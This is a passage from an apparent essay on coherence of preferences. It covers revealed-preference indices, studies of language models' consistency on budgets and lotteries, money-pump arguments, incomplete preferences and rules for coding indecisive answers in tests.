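| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 and 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 and 2 | 10 | 8 |

Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for 2 less, so she reveals a strict preference for each basket over the other.

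Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, measures how severe the violation is by how far we must shrink her budgets before the conflict disappears. Another basket counts as affordable only if it fits within the smaller budget. If we shrink her budgets to just below 80% of their original size, neither basket is affordable in the other week. Her index is therefore 0.8, which economists usually interpret as wasting up to 20% of her money. A shopper who satisfies GARP scores 1.

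But an index of 1 doesn't guarantee that the shopper satisfies GARP, as Andrews points out. Suppose she buys 4 apples and 3 pears in week 2. That basket costs 11, and in week 1 it would have cost exactly the 10 she spent. She still reveals a weak preference for the first basket in week 1 and a strict preference for the second in week 2, so she violates GARP. Yet shrinking her budgets by any amount makes the second basket unaffordable in week 1 and breaks the cycle, so her index is 1.

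Andrews proves that a tester can avoid such ties, with probability one, by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, provided that the chooser always spends the whole budget and considers each set of prices separately. Alternatively, the tester can use a money-pump index, which measures how much a trader could extract from the chooser and is positive whenever GARP fails. The Houtman–Maks index, the counterpart of counting deletions, gives the largest share of the choices that the tester can keep without a violation.

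### Tests of language models on budgets

The first budget tests of language models gave high scores. In a 2023 study that Andrews summarises, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets involving risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than the average for people in comparable experiments. Each task had only two goods, and the study used relatively few budgets.

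Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four newer models. In the risk task, a model divided 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates, after being told that each account had a 50% chance of being the one that paid. In the sharing task, it divided the points between itself and someone else. The researchers ran 100 simulations per model, each with 25 budgets.

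| Chooser | Average CCEI, risk | Average CCEI, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| People, range across earlier studies | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

All four models scored significantly higher than simulated agents that allocated points at random, so the budgets were varied enough to detect careless choices. However, a chooser can get a perfect score without comparing the options, by always giving half the points to each account. This satisfies GARP because an even split maximises the product of the two payoffs. The models could also see their earlier answers, since each new budget continued the same conversation.

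The smaller models, Llama and Qwen, became less consistent when Wang and colleagues put all 25 budgets in one prompt or replaced free allocation with 21 listed options, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek did not. Assigning an age, gender, education level, ethnicity or occupation made no significant difference to any of the models. By contrast, a 2025 study by Wen, which Andrews also summarises, found that roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that a model's score on one prompt will hold for another.

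### Tests of language models on lotteries and portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between portfolios in separate sessions, so a model could not refer to its earlier answers. One portfolio might offer an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer with a single label, without reasoning first. The researchers asked each question again with the labels swapped and combined the answers to remove any preference for a label or position.

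The transitivity test used triples in which the model's first two answers formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and checked whether the model chose A over C. Random answers would pass half the time. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, passed every time, and seven others passed at least 95% of the time. The results table lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 85.7%, but the paper's text gives 95.7% as the lowest score of any model.

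Every model also preferred a portfolio with a higher expected return and less risk to one that was worse on both. This is not dominance in the coherence criterion's sense, because the preferred portfolio can still pay less in some states, and the prompts did not give payoffs state by state. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the portfolio choices formed cycles, but not whether combinations of exchanges led to a loss.

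The correction for position was important because Gemma 4 (31B) and several other models gave almost all their probability to one label when both labels described the same portfolio.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested transitivity together with completeness, continuity and independence. Independence requires that a preference between two lotteries doesn't reverse when we mix each with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often, across model families and sizes. The researchers concluded that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality. This finding need not contradict Buchanan and Foster's high scores, because Tak and colleagues' summary score pools all four axioms, so a model can score low without its preferences forming cycles.

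A closer test of coherence would have models choose between options whose payoffs depend on the state, then check whether one set of probabilities fits all their choices. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a test of this kind in 2015 for budget choices, and it allows for risk aversion. Choices pass if they fit a positive probability for every state and a utility function in which an extra pound is never worth more when the chooser is richer.

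Suppose a chooser buys claims that each pay 1 on heads or 1 on tails. When heads claims cost 3 and tails claims cost 1, she buys 4 heads claims and 2 tails claims. When both cost 1, she buys 3 heads claims and 7 tails claims. She satisfies GARP, because the second portfolio would have cost 16 at the first prices, more than the 14 she spent. But if she maximised expected utility and disliked risk, she would buy more heads claims than tails claims at the first prices only if heads were at least three times as likely as tails. She would buy more tails claims than heads claims at equal prices only if tails were at least as likely as heads. No probability meets both conditions, so her choices don't fit expected utility with a dislike of risk.

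Andrews found no study that had applied this test, or a related one, to language models' choices. The closest evidence he cites is a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues, who asked models for their probabilities and found that those probabilities didn't fully explain the models' decisions.

Tak and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B often preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with an unknown chance. That preference alone is coherent, since the model may assign the unknown bet less than a 50% chance of winning. To show incoherence, a tester would also have to offer bets on the opposite outcomes. If the model again preferred the known chance, its answers would conflict in the same way as the cautious chooser's answers about Ellsberg's urn.

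## Is an incoherent chooser irrational?

The coherence criterion identifies exchanges that cancel out or leave a chooser worse off, but it does not settle whether making them is irrational. Someone who trades around a cycle of strict preferences ends up with what she started with, so she could say she has lost nothing. The best-known reply is that someone could charge her for each trade.

### Paying to go round in a circle

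In an example from Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a dean in 1955 has three contracts for a new member of staff.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

She prefers A to B and B to C, since each step up in rank lowers her pay by only $500. But she prefers C to A, because it pays $1,000 more. She starts with A. For $20 a trade, the dean lets her swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with A again and is $60 poorer. She pays each time because a strict preference should be worth at least some small amount to her, and the dean can make the fee as small as he likes.

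This works only if she doesn't foresee the later offers. Suppose she knows about all three, and knows that the dean will stop as soon as she refuses one. She can then reason backwards. She would accept the third offer, because she would rather pay $20 for A than keep B. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and $60 poorer, whereas refusing it would leave her with C for $20, which she prefers. So she accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends up with a contract she likes better than the one she had. Sobel, who had defended some cyclic preferences as reasonable, agreed in *Money Pumps* (2001) that a chooser who reasons backwards is safe from this scheme.

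The dean can do better by changing his offers. In Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight*, the trader keeps making offers after a refusal, so reasoning backwards no longer protects the chooser. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) improved on this. In the version in Gustafsson's book, the dean asks for his fee first.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
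|---|---|---|
| 1 | She pays $20, keeps A and gets no more offers | The dean makes offer 2 |
| 2 | She swaps A for B | The dean makes offer 3 |
| 3 | She swaps A for C | She keeps A |

She would accept offer 3, because she prefers C to A. At offer 2 she is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. At offer 1 she is choosing between B and A less $20, so she pays the $20. She could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

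This version also assumes less about her. When the trader repeats his offers, she has to predict what she would do after an irrational choice, and she may have no reason to trust herself then. Here her choice ends the trading, so she only needs to trust herself for as long as she has been rational.

She could escape by resolving in advance to refuse everything. But at offer 3 she has A, could have C for free, and prefers C. Gustafsson argues that refusing would mean acting against her preference for the sake of a plan. If she instead changes her preferences to suit the plan, she has given up the cycle, which is what the argument is meant to show she should do. Both points rely on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only the options still open to her matter to a choice. A defender of cycles can reject this principle, since people who keep to their plans don't usually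 seem irrational. Much of the remaining dispute is about it.

The objection that she will never meet such a dean is less convincing. The argument is meant to show a fault in her preferences, and Gustafsson replies that her rationality shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet.

Another objection is that the same argument would make it irrational to prefer more money to less. Suppose a trader offers someone more and more money in an endless series of trades, but takes it all back, with a fee, if she accepts every one. If she prefers more money to less, it seems she should accept each trade, but then she ends up with less than she started with. Gustafsson answers that rationality cannot require her to accept them all. If it did, she would foresee at the first offer that she would go on to accept every trade and lose money, so she would refuse.

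The argument also covers cycles with only one strict preference. Suppose a coffee drinker is indifferent between cups A and B and between B and C, but would pay more than 3p to have A instead of C. Because she prefers more money to less, she prefers C to B with a 1p charge, B with a 1p charge to A with a 3p charge, and A with a 3p charge to C. A trader can exploit this cycle of strict preferences in the same way. Gustafsson reaches this result without assuming that her preferences are complete. The condition he defends here is Suzumura consistency under another name, so for options with no known payoffs, the money-pump argument rules out the same preferences as the coherence criterion.

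### Comparisons that no probability fits

Some incoherent rankings contain no cycle. Icard's *Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability* (2016) proves that a person's judgments about which of two events is more likely leave her systematically open to dominated choices if and only if no probability, or set of probabilities, represents those judgments.

The ranking on five states that put "a, b or c" above "d or e" shows how this can happen. When the chooser trades on its four conflicting preferences, she gets back exactly the bets she gave up. But each preference is strict, so she should be willing to pay a little to act on it. If she pays a penny for each trade, she ends up 4p poorer whichever state occurs.

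Icard's proof uses Pearce's lemma from game theory. The lemma is that if no probability makes an act the best choice, some random mixture of the other acts does better in every state. It is closely related to the duality theorem that guarantees either a faulty combination of exchanges or a probability that fits the exchanges.

The theorem works in both directions, so if some probability fits her judgments, acting on them cannot lead to this kind of loss. A set of probabilities is also enough, so she doesn't have to compare every pair of events. She can say one event is more likely than another when every probability in the set agrees, and otherwise say nothing.

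### Why gaps are harder to exploit

A trader might also be able to exploit someone whose preferences have gaps. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives the example of a person who cannot compare a Fabergé egg with her long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to either doesn't help her decide. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. A trader offers her the album in exchange for both, then offers her the egg alone in exchange for the album. If she accepts both trades, she has the egg again but has lost a dollar.

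However, she doesn't prefer to make either trade, so under the coherence criterion she has agreed to neither. She can protect herself by refusing just one of them. The professor with cyclic preferences could protect herself only by refusing something she wanted more than what she had.

Thornley suggests that such a chooser adopt a general policy of never choosing anything she considers worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she would keep the album rather than take the egg alone.

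This policy never makes her act against a preference, provided that she knows what choices are coming and her strict preferences are transitive. Suppose she turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. At least one of them is not worse than A, because otherwise she would have foreseen this and kept A. If B is worse than A, the policy requires her to take C. This would go against her preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, which contradicts the fact that at least one of them is not.

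A coherent record doesn't always meet the transitivity condition. Someone may prefer A to B and B to C without having compared A with C. If she has turned down A, the policy rules out B and requires her to take C, although she prefers B. She can fix this by adding the preference for A over C that her other answers imply.

Gustafsson has a more elaborate scheme meant to force such a chooser to pay. Suppose she now has only the egg, and again a dollar or two doesn't change how it compares with the album.

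| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She pays $1 and keeps the egg | Offer 2 |
| 2 | She pays $2 and keeps the egg | Offer 3 |
| 3 | She swaps the egg for the album | Offer 4 |
| 4 | She swaps the egg for the album and pays $1 | She keeps the egg |

At offer 4 she has no preference, so she might accept. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with the album and $1 less, which is worse than the album she could have had, and it couldn't lead to anything she prefers to the album. She would therefore accept offer 3 as a precaution. At offer 2 she would then be choosing between the album and the egg less $2, and might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore cost her $2 instead of $1 and couldn't get her anything she likes better, so she pays the $1.

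Under Thornley's policy she can keep the egg. Once she has refused the album at offer 3, she won't pay an extra dollar for it at offer 4, so she has nothing to guard against. Gustafsson objects that by then the free album is gone and shouldn't affect her choice. He accepts that keeping the egg would not go against her preferences, but sees nothing irrational in paying for the album. Even if he is right, this shows only that she could rationally depart from her policy. If she knows that she won't, it is hard to see why she should pay to protect herself. Gustafsson says she should take the precaution even if she is certain what she would choose, but this is much less plausible than the claim that she shouldn't pay to end up with what she started with.

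*Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto, 2016) proposes a different rule, in which the chooser considers every coherent way of completing her preferences. This rule is immune to a money pump that the philosopher Martin Peterson designed for incomplete preferences.

### Are there coherence theorems?

Thornley's title refers to a claim often made in AI safety, that certain theorems show an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility. Thornley checked the theorems people cite and found none that shows this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage give the axioms an agent must satisfy to count as maximising expected utility, but they don't deal with losses. The Dutch book theorems do, but they are about degrees of belief. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

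This is consistent with Pedersen and Alexander's extension theorem, which shows that a coherent chooser could fill the gaps in her preferences. The theorem doesn't show that she will lose anything by leaving them unfilled.

Someone with a preference gap, who neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them, can refuse to swap one for the other. One reply is that a trader can get her to swap in whichever direction suits him, since she has no preference against it, but this treats the gap as indifference.

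A better reply is that refusing trades can also make her miss out on money. Suppose she has only the egg and could first swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. If she trades only when she prefers what she is offered, she refuses the first swap and misses a free dollar. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents* concludes that any agent whose strategy isn't dominated must be maximising a utility function. Thornley objected that they considered only one rule for choosing with incomplete preferences, under which the agent turns down a trade if any of its several utility functions ranks the new option lower. He accepts that this rule can lead to dominated strategies, but a less short-sighted rule would let her make both swaps.

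Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a choice rule for agents with incomplete preferences, meant to ensure that the agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. A commenter objected that the agent seems to pick a plan at the start and then act as though its preferences were complete. If so, the gaps in its preferences are harmless, but they affect only its first choice.

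This exchange shows a limit of the coherence criterion, which tests only for losses from the exchanges a chooser has agreed to, not for gains she misses by refusing. A person who refuses every exchange is perfectly coherent, although she may end up much poorer than she could have been.

### When exchanges do not add up

The criterion assumes that if each exchange is acceptable, all of them together are too, which is often false for ordinary goods. A hiker with two bottles of water might give up either one for a map, but she wouldn't give up both for two copies of the map.

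The same problem arises with money. The cautious person prefers a certain £4 to £9 on heads, and also to £9 on tails. If she values a sum at its square root, £4 is worth 2 to her and £9 is worth 3. If the coin is also fair, each bet has an expected utility of 1.5, so she is right to take the £4.

| Scale | She gives up | She receives |
|---|---|---|
| Pounds | (9, 9) | (8, 8) |
| Units of value | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

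She looks incoherent in pounds but not in units of value. But the second row doesn't describe anything she could hold. If she received both payments, she would have £8, which is worth about 2.8 to her, not 4. The totals make sense only if value rises linearly with money.

One way to get such a scale is to reward her with lottery tickets for a single prize. If there are 100 tickets, each one adds one percentage point to her chance of winning, whether it is her first or her fiftieth. Someone who maximises expected utility then values every ticket equally, even if she dislikes risking money.

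Some people don't value chances this way. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a person prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since she might get nothing either way. No scale can fit both preferences, because if getting nothing is worth zero, the first requires $3 million to be worth less than twice as much as $1 million, and the second requires it to be worth more than twice as much.

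Gustafsson argues that a trader can exploit an incoherent chooser. Suppose she has a one-in-three chance of $3 million, decided in two stages. She has a two-in-three chance of reaching the second stage, where a fair coin decides whether she wins. The trader asks for a small fee to leave her alone. If she refuses and reaches the second stage, he will offer her a certain $1 million in place of the coin toss, and she will accept. Refusing the fee therefore gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than her original chance, so she pays. She could have kept her original chance for free by refusing both the fee and the later trade.

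So coherence is compatible with a dislike of risking money, but not with a dislike of risking units of value. The argument against disliking risks to value again depends on Decision-Tree Separability, because she could also escape by resolving to refuse the $1 million. Anyone who thinks such resolve is rational can defend her.

A verdict of incoherence can also mislead when the chooser's choices affect which state occurs. Suppose one bet pays a student 10 if she passes an exam, and another pays her 10 if she fails. Having the first bet would make her study, giving her an 80% chance of passing. Having the second would make her stop studying, giving her an 80% chance of failing. Leaving aside the effort of studying, each bet is worth 8 to her, so she prefers either one to a certain 6. According to the criterion, these two choices together give up 12 to receive 10, whether she passes or fails.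 But her preferences make sense because she would only ever have one of the bets, and it would change her chances. A tester can avoid this problem by using states the chooser cannot influence, such as a coin toss.

### Negative Dominance

When preferences are incomplete, adding up gains can conflict with another plausible principle. The main example in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) is a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. She prefers (1, 1), a gain of one apple and one orange, to no change. But she cannot compare no change with (4, −2), a gain of four apples and a loss of two oranges, or with (−2, 4).

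Suppose a fair coin decides which of those two changes she gets. On average she gains one apple and one orange, which she would like however she might eventually weigh the two fruits against each other.

| Weight on apples | Weight on oranges | Value of (4, −2) | Value of (−2, 4) | Value of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3/4 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

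It seems she should prefer the lottery to no change. But she will get one of the two outcomes, not their average, and she doesn't prefer either outcome to what she has. Lederman generalizes this into a principle he calls Negative Dominance: if someone strictly prefers one lottery to another, she must strictly prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

He then shows that the principle conflicts with Independence, the axiom that mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion doesn't change which is better. If she values each fruit on its own in proportion to its quantity, she is indifferent between no change and an even chance of gaining or losing four apples, and likewise for oranges. By Independence, she is also indifferent between no change and an equal chance of the four outcomes in the first column below.

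| Original outcome | Improved outcome |
|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| (0, −4) | (4, −4) |
| (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| (−4, 0) | (−4, 4) |

Two of the outcomes in the second column are better than before and the others are the same, so she prefers the improved lottery to no change. In the first two rows, she is sure of four apples and has an even chance of losing four oranges, which is as good as (4, −2). In the last two, she is sure of four oranges and has an even chance of losing four apples, which is as good as (−2, 4). She must therefore prefer an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4) to no change, which violates Negative Dominance.

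Lederman gives up Independence and proves that a reasonably strong theory without it is consistent. He points out that an even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2) has the same average as the original lottery. The chooser might sensibly prefer this new lottery to no change without preferring the original lottery to no change, because one of the new outcomes, (4, 4), is better than what she has.

The coherence criterion doesn't settle the matter, because her record is still coherent if she has no preference between the lottery and no change. A missing comparison cannot conflict with anything. Her record would be incoherent if she strictly preferred no change to the lottery. But the result does weaken the claim that a coherent record commits her to new preferences. Her other answers imply that she should want the lottery, but someone who accepts Negative Dominance can reject that implication while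 her preferences have gaps. If she fills the gaps by settling on weights for the two fruits, the conflict disappears, because under any weights at least one of the two outcomes is better than no change.

### Are any cycles rational?

Some philosophers and economists accept that cycles are incoherent in the criterion's sense but deny that they are irrational. One defence is Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's regret theory, from 1982. In this theory, someone choosing between two gambles compares what she would get from each in every possible state. Large differences count disproportionately because missing out on a lot is especially painful.

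Suppose she squares each difference, keeps its sign, and chooses the gamble with the positive total. The three states below are equally likely.

| She prefers | To | Differences | Squared, with signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | (3, 2, 1) | −1, −1, +2 | −1, −1, +4 | +2 |
| (1, 3, 2) | (2, 1, 3) | −1, +2, −1 | −1, +4, −1 | +2 |
| (3, 2, 1) | (1, 3, 2) | +2, −1, −1 | +4, −1, −1 | +2 |

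This is a cycle, and it runs in the opposite direction to the one we get by counting the states in which each gamble does better. Loomes and Sugden argued that if people do feel regret, it isn't irrational for them to take it into account.

Peter Fishburn developed a related theory, also in 1982. He assigned a number to each pair of options rather than to each option, positive if the chooser prefers the first and negative if she prefers the second. For lotteries, he averaged these numbers over the possible outcomes. The theory doesn't require transitivity, but she can still use it to choose. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 1. A lottery with an equal chance of each option scores 0 against A, which is the average of 0 for getting A, −1 for B and +1 for C. It also scores 0 against B and against C, so she doesn't prefer any of the three options to the lottery. This answers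 the complaint that someone with cyclic preferences has nothing acceptable to choose. A trader could still exploit her, however, because after the lottery she has one of the three options and prefers another.

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin defend cyclic preferences on moral grounds. A slightly milder pain that lasts ten times as long seems worse than a year of agony. We can keep making the pain a little milder and ten times longer until we reach a very mild ache that lasts for an immense time. Each step seems to make things worse, yet many people think the year of agony is worse than the ache. Temkin explains this by arguing that different considerations matter in different comparisons. Duration can decide between two similar pains, but it cannot make a mild ache as bad as agony. If he is right, "worse than" itself isn't transitive, and someone with cyclic preferences may be judging correctly.

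We could instead reject one of the judgments. After twenty steps the ache lasts 10²⁰ years, about seven billion times the age of the universe, and we have little reason to trust our intuitions about a pain that long. But Temkin's opponents still have to say which judgment is mistaken, and all the steps seem about equally plausible.

Warren Quinn's self-torturer example doesn't depend on such long periods. A man wears a device that delivers an electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up. At 1,000 he would be in agony, and would gladly return the $10 million to be back at 0. Quinn thought these preferences were understandable, and that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep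 to it. Gustafsson thinks this kind of resolve is irrational.

A critic can point out that the 1,000 steps take the man from no pain to a pain he considers worse than losing $10 million. If the harm of each step adds up to the total, the average step must be worse for him than losing the $10,000 he receives for it, so he is wrong to accept them all. Quinn's defender will deny that a step the man can't feel harms him. Gustafsson answers this with a similar case about coffee. Two cups may taste the same when we compare them directly, but if only one of them tastes different from a third cup, we have found a difference between them. The man might likewise tell two settings apart by comparing each with a much lower one.

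### How finely to describe the options

We might also defend a chooser by showing that her preferences never formed a cycle. John Broome describes Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly.

Maurice seems to have cyclic preferences, but staying at home isn't the same option in both comparisons. If we treat the two cases separately, he has an ordinary ranking of four options. From best to worst, they are staying at home without being a coward, going to Rome, going mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward.

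But we can redescribe the options in any cycle this way. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If we describe each option by what she turned down to get it, A chosen over B and A chosen over C count as different outcomes. The three options become six, and each appears in only one of her comparisons, so a cycle is impossible whatever she answers. Transitivity and the coherence criterion's ban on cycles would then rule out nothing.

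Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice can reasonably care whether he is a coward, so his two ways of staying at home are different outcomes. Someone who prefers A to B only on Tuesdays, and can't say what difference the day makes, can't count A on a Tuesday as a different outcome from A on another day.

Gustafsson adopts a version of the same rule, under which some preferences count as cyclic again. Suppose Maurice also prefers mountaineering to staying at home with Rome as the only alternative. He could never face that choice, because if mountaineering were on offer, Rome would not be the only alternative. But if his concern is cowardice, we should describe the option as staying at home without being a coward, and he could face a choice between that and mountaineering. His preferences then form a cycle, which a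 trader could exploit.

The rule also affects regret theory. If it is rational to care about what we could have had, then winning 1 when the other gamble would have paid 3 is a different outcome from winning 1 when it would have paid 2. The three gambles then become six, and the regretful chooser's preferences no longer form a cycle. If such regret is irrational, the original descriptions were correct and the chooser is incoherent. Gustafsson thinks a similar feeling is irrational: minding, for its own sake, that someone has just money-pumped us, when the money is already gone.

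To apply the rule, a tester therefore has to judge which differences a rational chooser could care about, and the coherence criterion doesn't specify them. In the case of GPT-OSS 20B, she would have to decide whether sacrificing the athlete instead of the executive differs morally from sacrificing the athlete instead of the old woman. Someone who thinks we owe special protection to the old might say that it does, but this wouldn't help explain the model's answers, because the model chose to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

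## How can a test tell preference, indifference and lack of preference apart?

A tester has to interpret each of GPT-OSS 20B's answers before judging them. When a model must choose between two options, it may name A because it strictly prefers A, because it finds the options equally good and picks arbitrarily, or because it can't rank them but the prompt demands an answer. These differences matter to the coherence criterion because a strict preference can complete a faulty cycle, while indifference commits the model to swapping in either direction and a lack of preference commits it to nothing.

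### How coding the answers changes the verdict

Suppose a tester asks a model about three pairs of options, 20 times each.

| Pair | Answers |
|---|---|
| A or B | A 12 times, B 8 times |
| B or C | B 12 times, C 8 times |
| A or C | A 18 times, C 2 times |

To apply the criterion, she needs a rule for turning these counts into comparisons. In the three rules below, a split is close if neither option gets at least 15 answers.

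| Rule | Recorded comparisons | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: the more frequent answer is a strict preference | A over B, B over C, A over C | Yes |
| Ties: a close split is indifference | A indifferent to B, B indifferent to C, A over C | No |
| Gaps: a close split is a missing comparison | A over C | Yes |

The ties rule makes the model look like the coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar, even though it seems more careful than the majority rule. A chooser with an ordinary ranking could give these answers if she values B between A and C and makes more mistakes when two options are close in value. She will then choose A over C more reliably than she chooses A over B or B over C, and the incoherence will come from the tester's rule.

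The choice of rule can also determine whether the test finds a cycle. Suppose the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 12 times out of 20. Under the majority rule, these answers form a cycle of strict preferences. Under the ties rule they count as indifference between all three options, and under the gaps rule they count as no preference, so the model passes under both. More answers would show whether 12 out of 20 was due to chance, but not whether an even split means indifference or a lack of preference.

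Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned in 1959 that an analyst could explain every reversal and every cycle as indifference, which "would probably make indifference all-pervasive". In the first set of answers, C beat A twice, so this rule would make all three options equal and the record coherent, and almost any other record would pass too. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), which quotes the warning, accepts the risk but argues that an analyst can control it by searching for the ranking, with or without ties, that best matches each person's choices.

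We can't avoid the problem by assuming ties are rare. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) analysed laboratory choices, made for real rewards, in which subjects could select more than one option. For 83% of one group of subjects, the best-fitting preferences included at least one tie, and the average was more than three.

A test can miscode an answer even when the chooser says she is undecided. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) gives her a third answer and records it as a tie. This is harmless there because the model doesn't require transitive preferences. But suppose a tester applied the coherence criterion to someone who can't rank a job on a fishing boat against a teaching job, with or without moving costs. Recording both answers as ties would make her look incoherent, although she has only said that she can't decide.

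### Why a chooser may not decide

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) describes two choices about where to send a runaway trolley. In one, it will hit either the chooser's mother or a thousand strangers, and in the other, either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. The chooser may have no decisive answer in either case, but for opposite reasons. In the paper's model, a person has several priorities, each with its own complete and transitive ranking of the options. She is in conflict when strong priorities favour different options, and indifferent when no priority gives her much reason to choose.

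If a tester forces her to choose, she may answer at random whether she is conflicted or indifferent. She may also settle every conflict by a fixed habit, such as always following the same priority, which makes her look decisive. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report indecision substantially reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when one answer covered both conflict and indifference. A coherence test needs to separate the two, though, because only the indifferent chooser has agreed to swap.

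Flanigan and Si also point out that some priorities apply to a whole pattern of decisions. Someone may want harm not to fall disproportionately on one group, so her choice of whom to spare in one case depends on whom she spares in others. Her answers to isolated pairs may then look inconsistent even though she has a clear aim.

### Asking about each exchange

Given two options, a chooser might trade one way only, both ways, one way while undecided about the other, or neither way. A tester can find out which of these four cases applies by asking the model two questions in separate conversations: "You have B. Would you give it up for A?" and "You have A. Would you give it up for B?" The model may answer yes, no or undecided.

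| Give up B for A? | Give up A for B? | Category | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | One way only | Strict preference for A |
| Yes | Yes | Both ways | Indifference |
| Yes | Undecided | One way, the other undecided | Weak preference for A, perhaps strict |
| No or undecided | No or undecided | Neither way | No preference |

A forced choice can't show that a chooser would make a trade but is undecided about the reverse. Suppose she would give up B for A, C for B and A for C, and is undecided about each reverse trade. Under Pedersen and Alexander's convention, the absence of the reverse trades from the record turns these into three strict preferences, which form an incoherent cycle. The record is coherent if strict preferences are listed separately, as Regoli does, because the chooser may turn out to be indifferent between all three.

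*Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2015) traces a well-developed theory for such questions to Peter Williams, who simplified de Finetti's method by asking a person only which gambles she would accept. Accepting a gamble commits her to whatever gain or loss it brings. If each pair of numbers gives the payoffs for the two outcomes of a coin toss, giving up (2, 2) for (5, 0) amounts to accepting the gamble (3, −2), and the reverse swap amounts to accepting (−3, 2). She can rationally decline both. But if she accepts both (1, −2) and (−2, 1), she loses one unit whichever way the coin lands.

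A model that refused every swap would always pass, so a tester should report how many swaps the model accepted along with the verdict. Refusals are also ambiguous, because a model may tend to keep whatever the prompt says it has. Someone with one of two identical mugs might not bother to swap it for the other, but she should agree if offered a small bonus. If she cannot rank her mug against a book, she may refuse to swap them even with the bonus.

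### What models do when they may decline

Researchers more commonly ask one question with extra answer options. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 language models say that two options were equal, or that the choice depended on the situation or they couldn't decide. In one task, the models were asked which of two values, such as privacy or truthfulness, should take priority, with no context given. This task covered 16 values in five wordings. In the other, the models were asked to choose between two actions in 3,000 detailed dilemmas.

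On the questions about values, models gave a neutral answer between 48.2% and 100% of the time. In the dilemmas, Llama models still mostly chose an action, while some small Mistral models were neutral nearly every time. Gemma-3-4B answered "equal" in about 70% of cases. A forced choice would have made all of these neutral answers look like preferences.

The neutral answers seem to carry some information. Mahajan and colleagues dropped them, ranked the 16 values from the remaining answers, and compared this ranking with one based on forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation was about 0.7, up from about 0.2 when the model was also forced to choose between values. This suggests that the model often declined to choose when its preference was weak or absent. When models could also be neutral in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to zero or below, because the few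 remaining choices gave an unreliable ranking.

It makes sense for a coherence test to drop the answers where the model couldn't decide, but not the ones where it called the options equal. Two ties and a strict preference can form an incoherent cycle, which the test would miss if it dropped the ties. The prompts also combine "it depends" with "I cannot decide", but someone who says that the choice between privacy and security depends on the situation might have a firm preference in every particular situation. This possibility explains neutral answers less well in the dilemmas, because they describe a particular situation.

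Some of the neutral answers may also come from a bias toward certain option labels. "Equal" was always option C and "depends" always option D, so a model biased toward either label would look neutral more often than it should. Swapping the two values doesn't correct for this. A tester would also have to vary the labels of the neutral answers.

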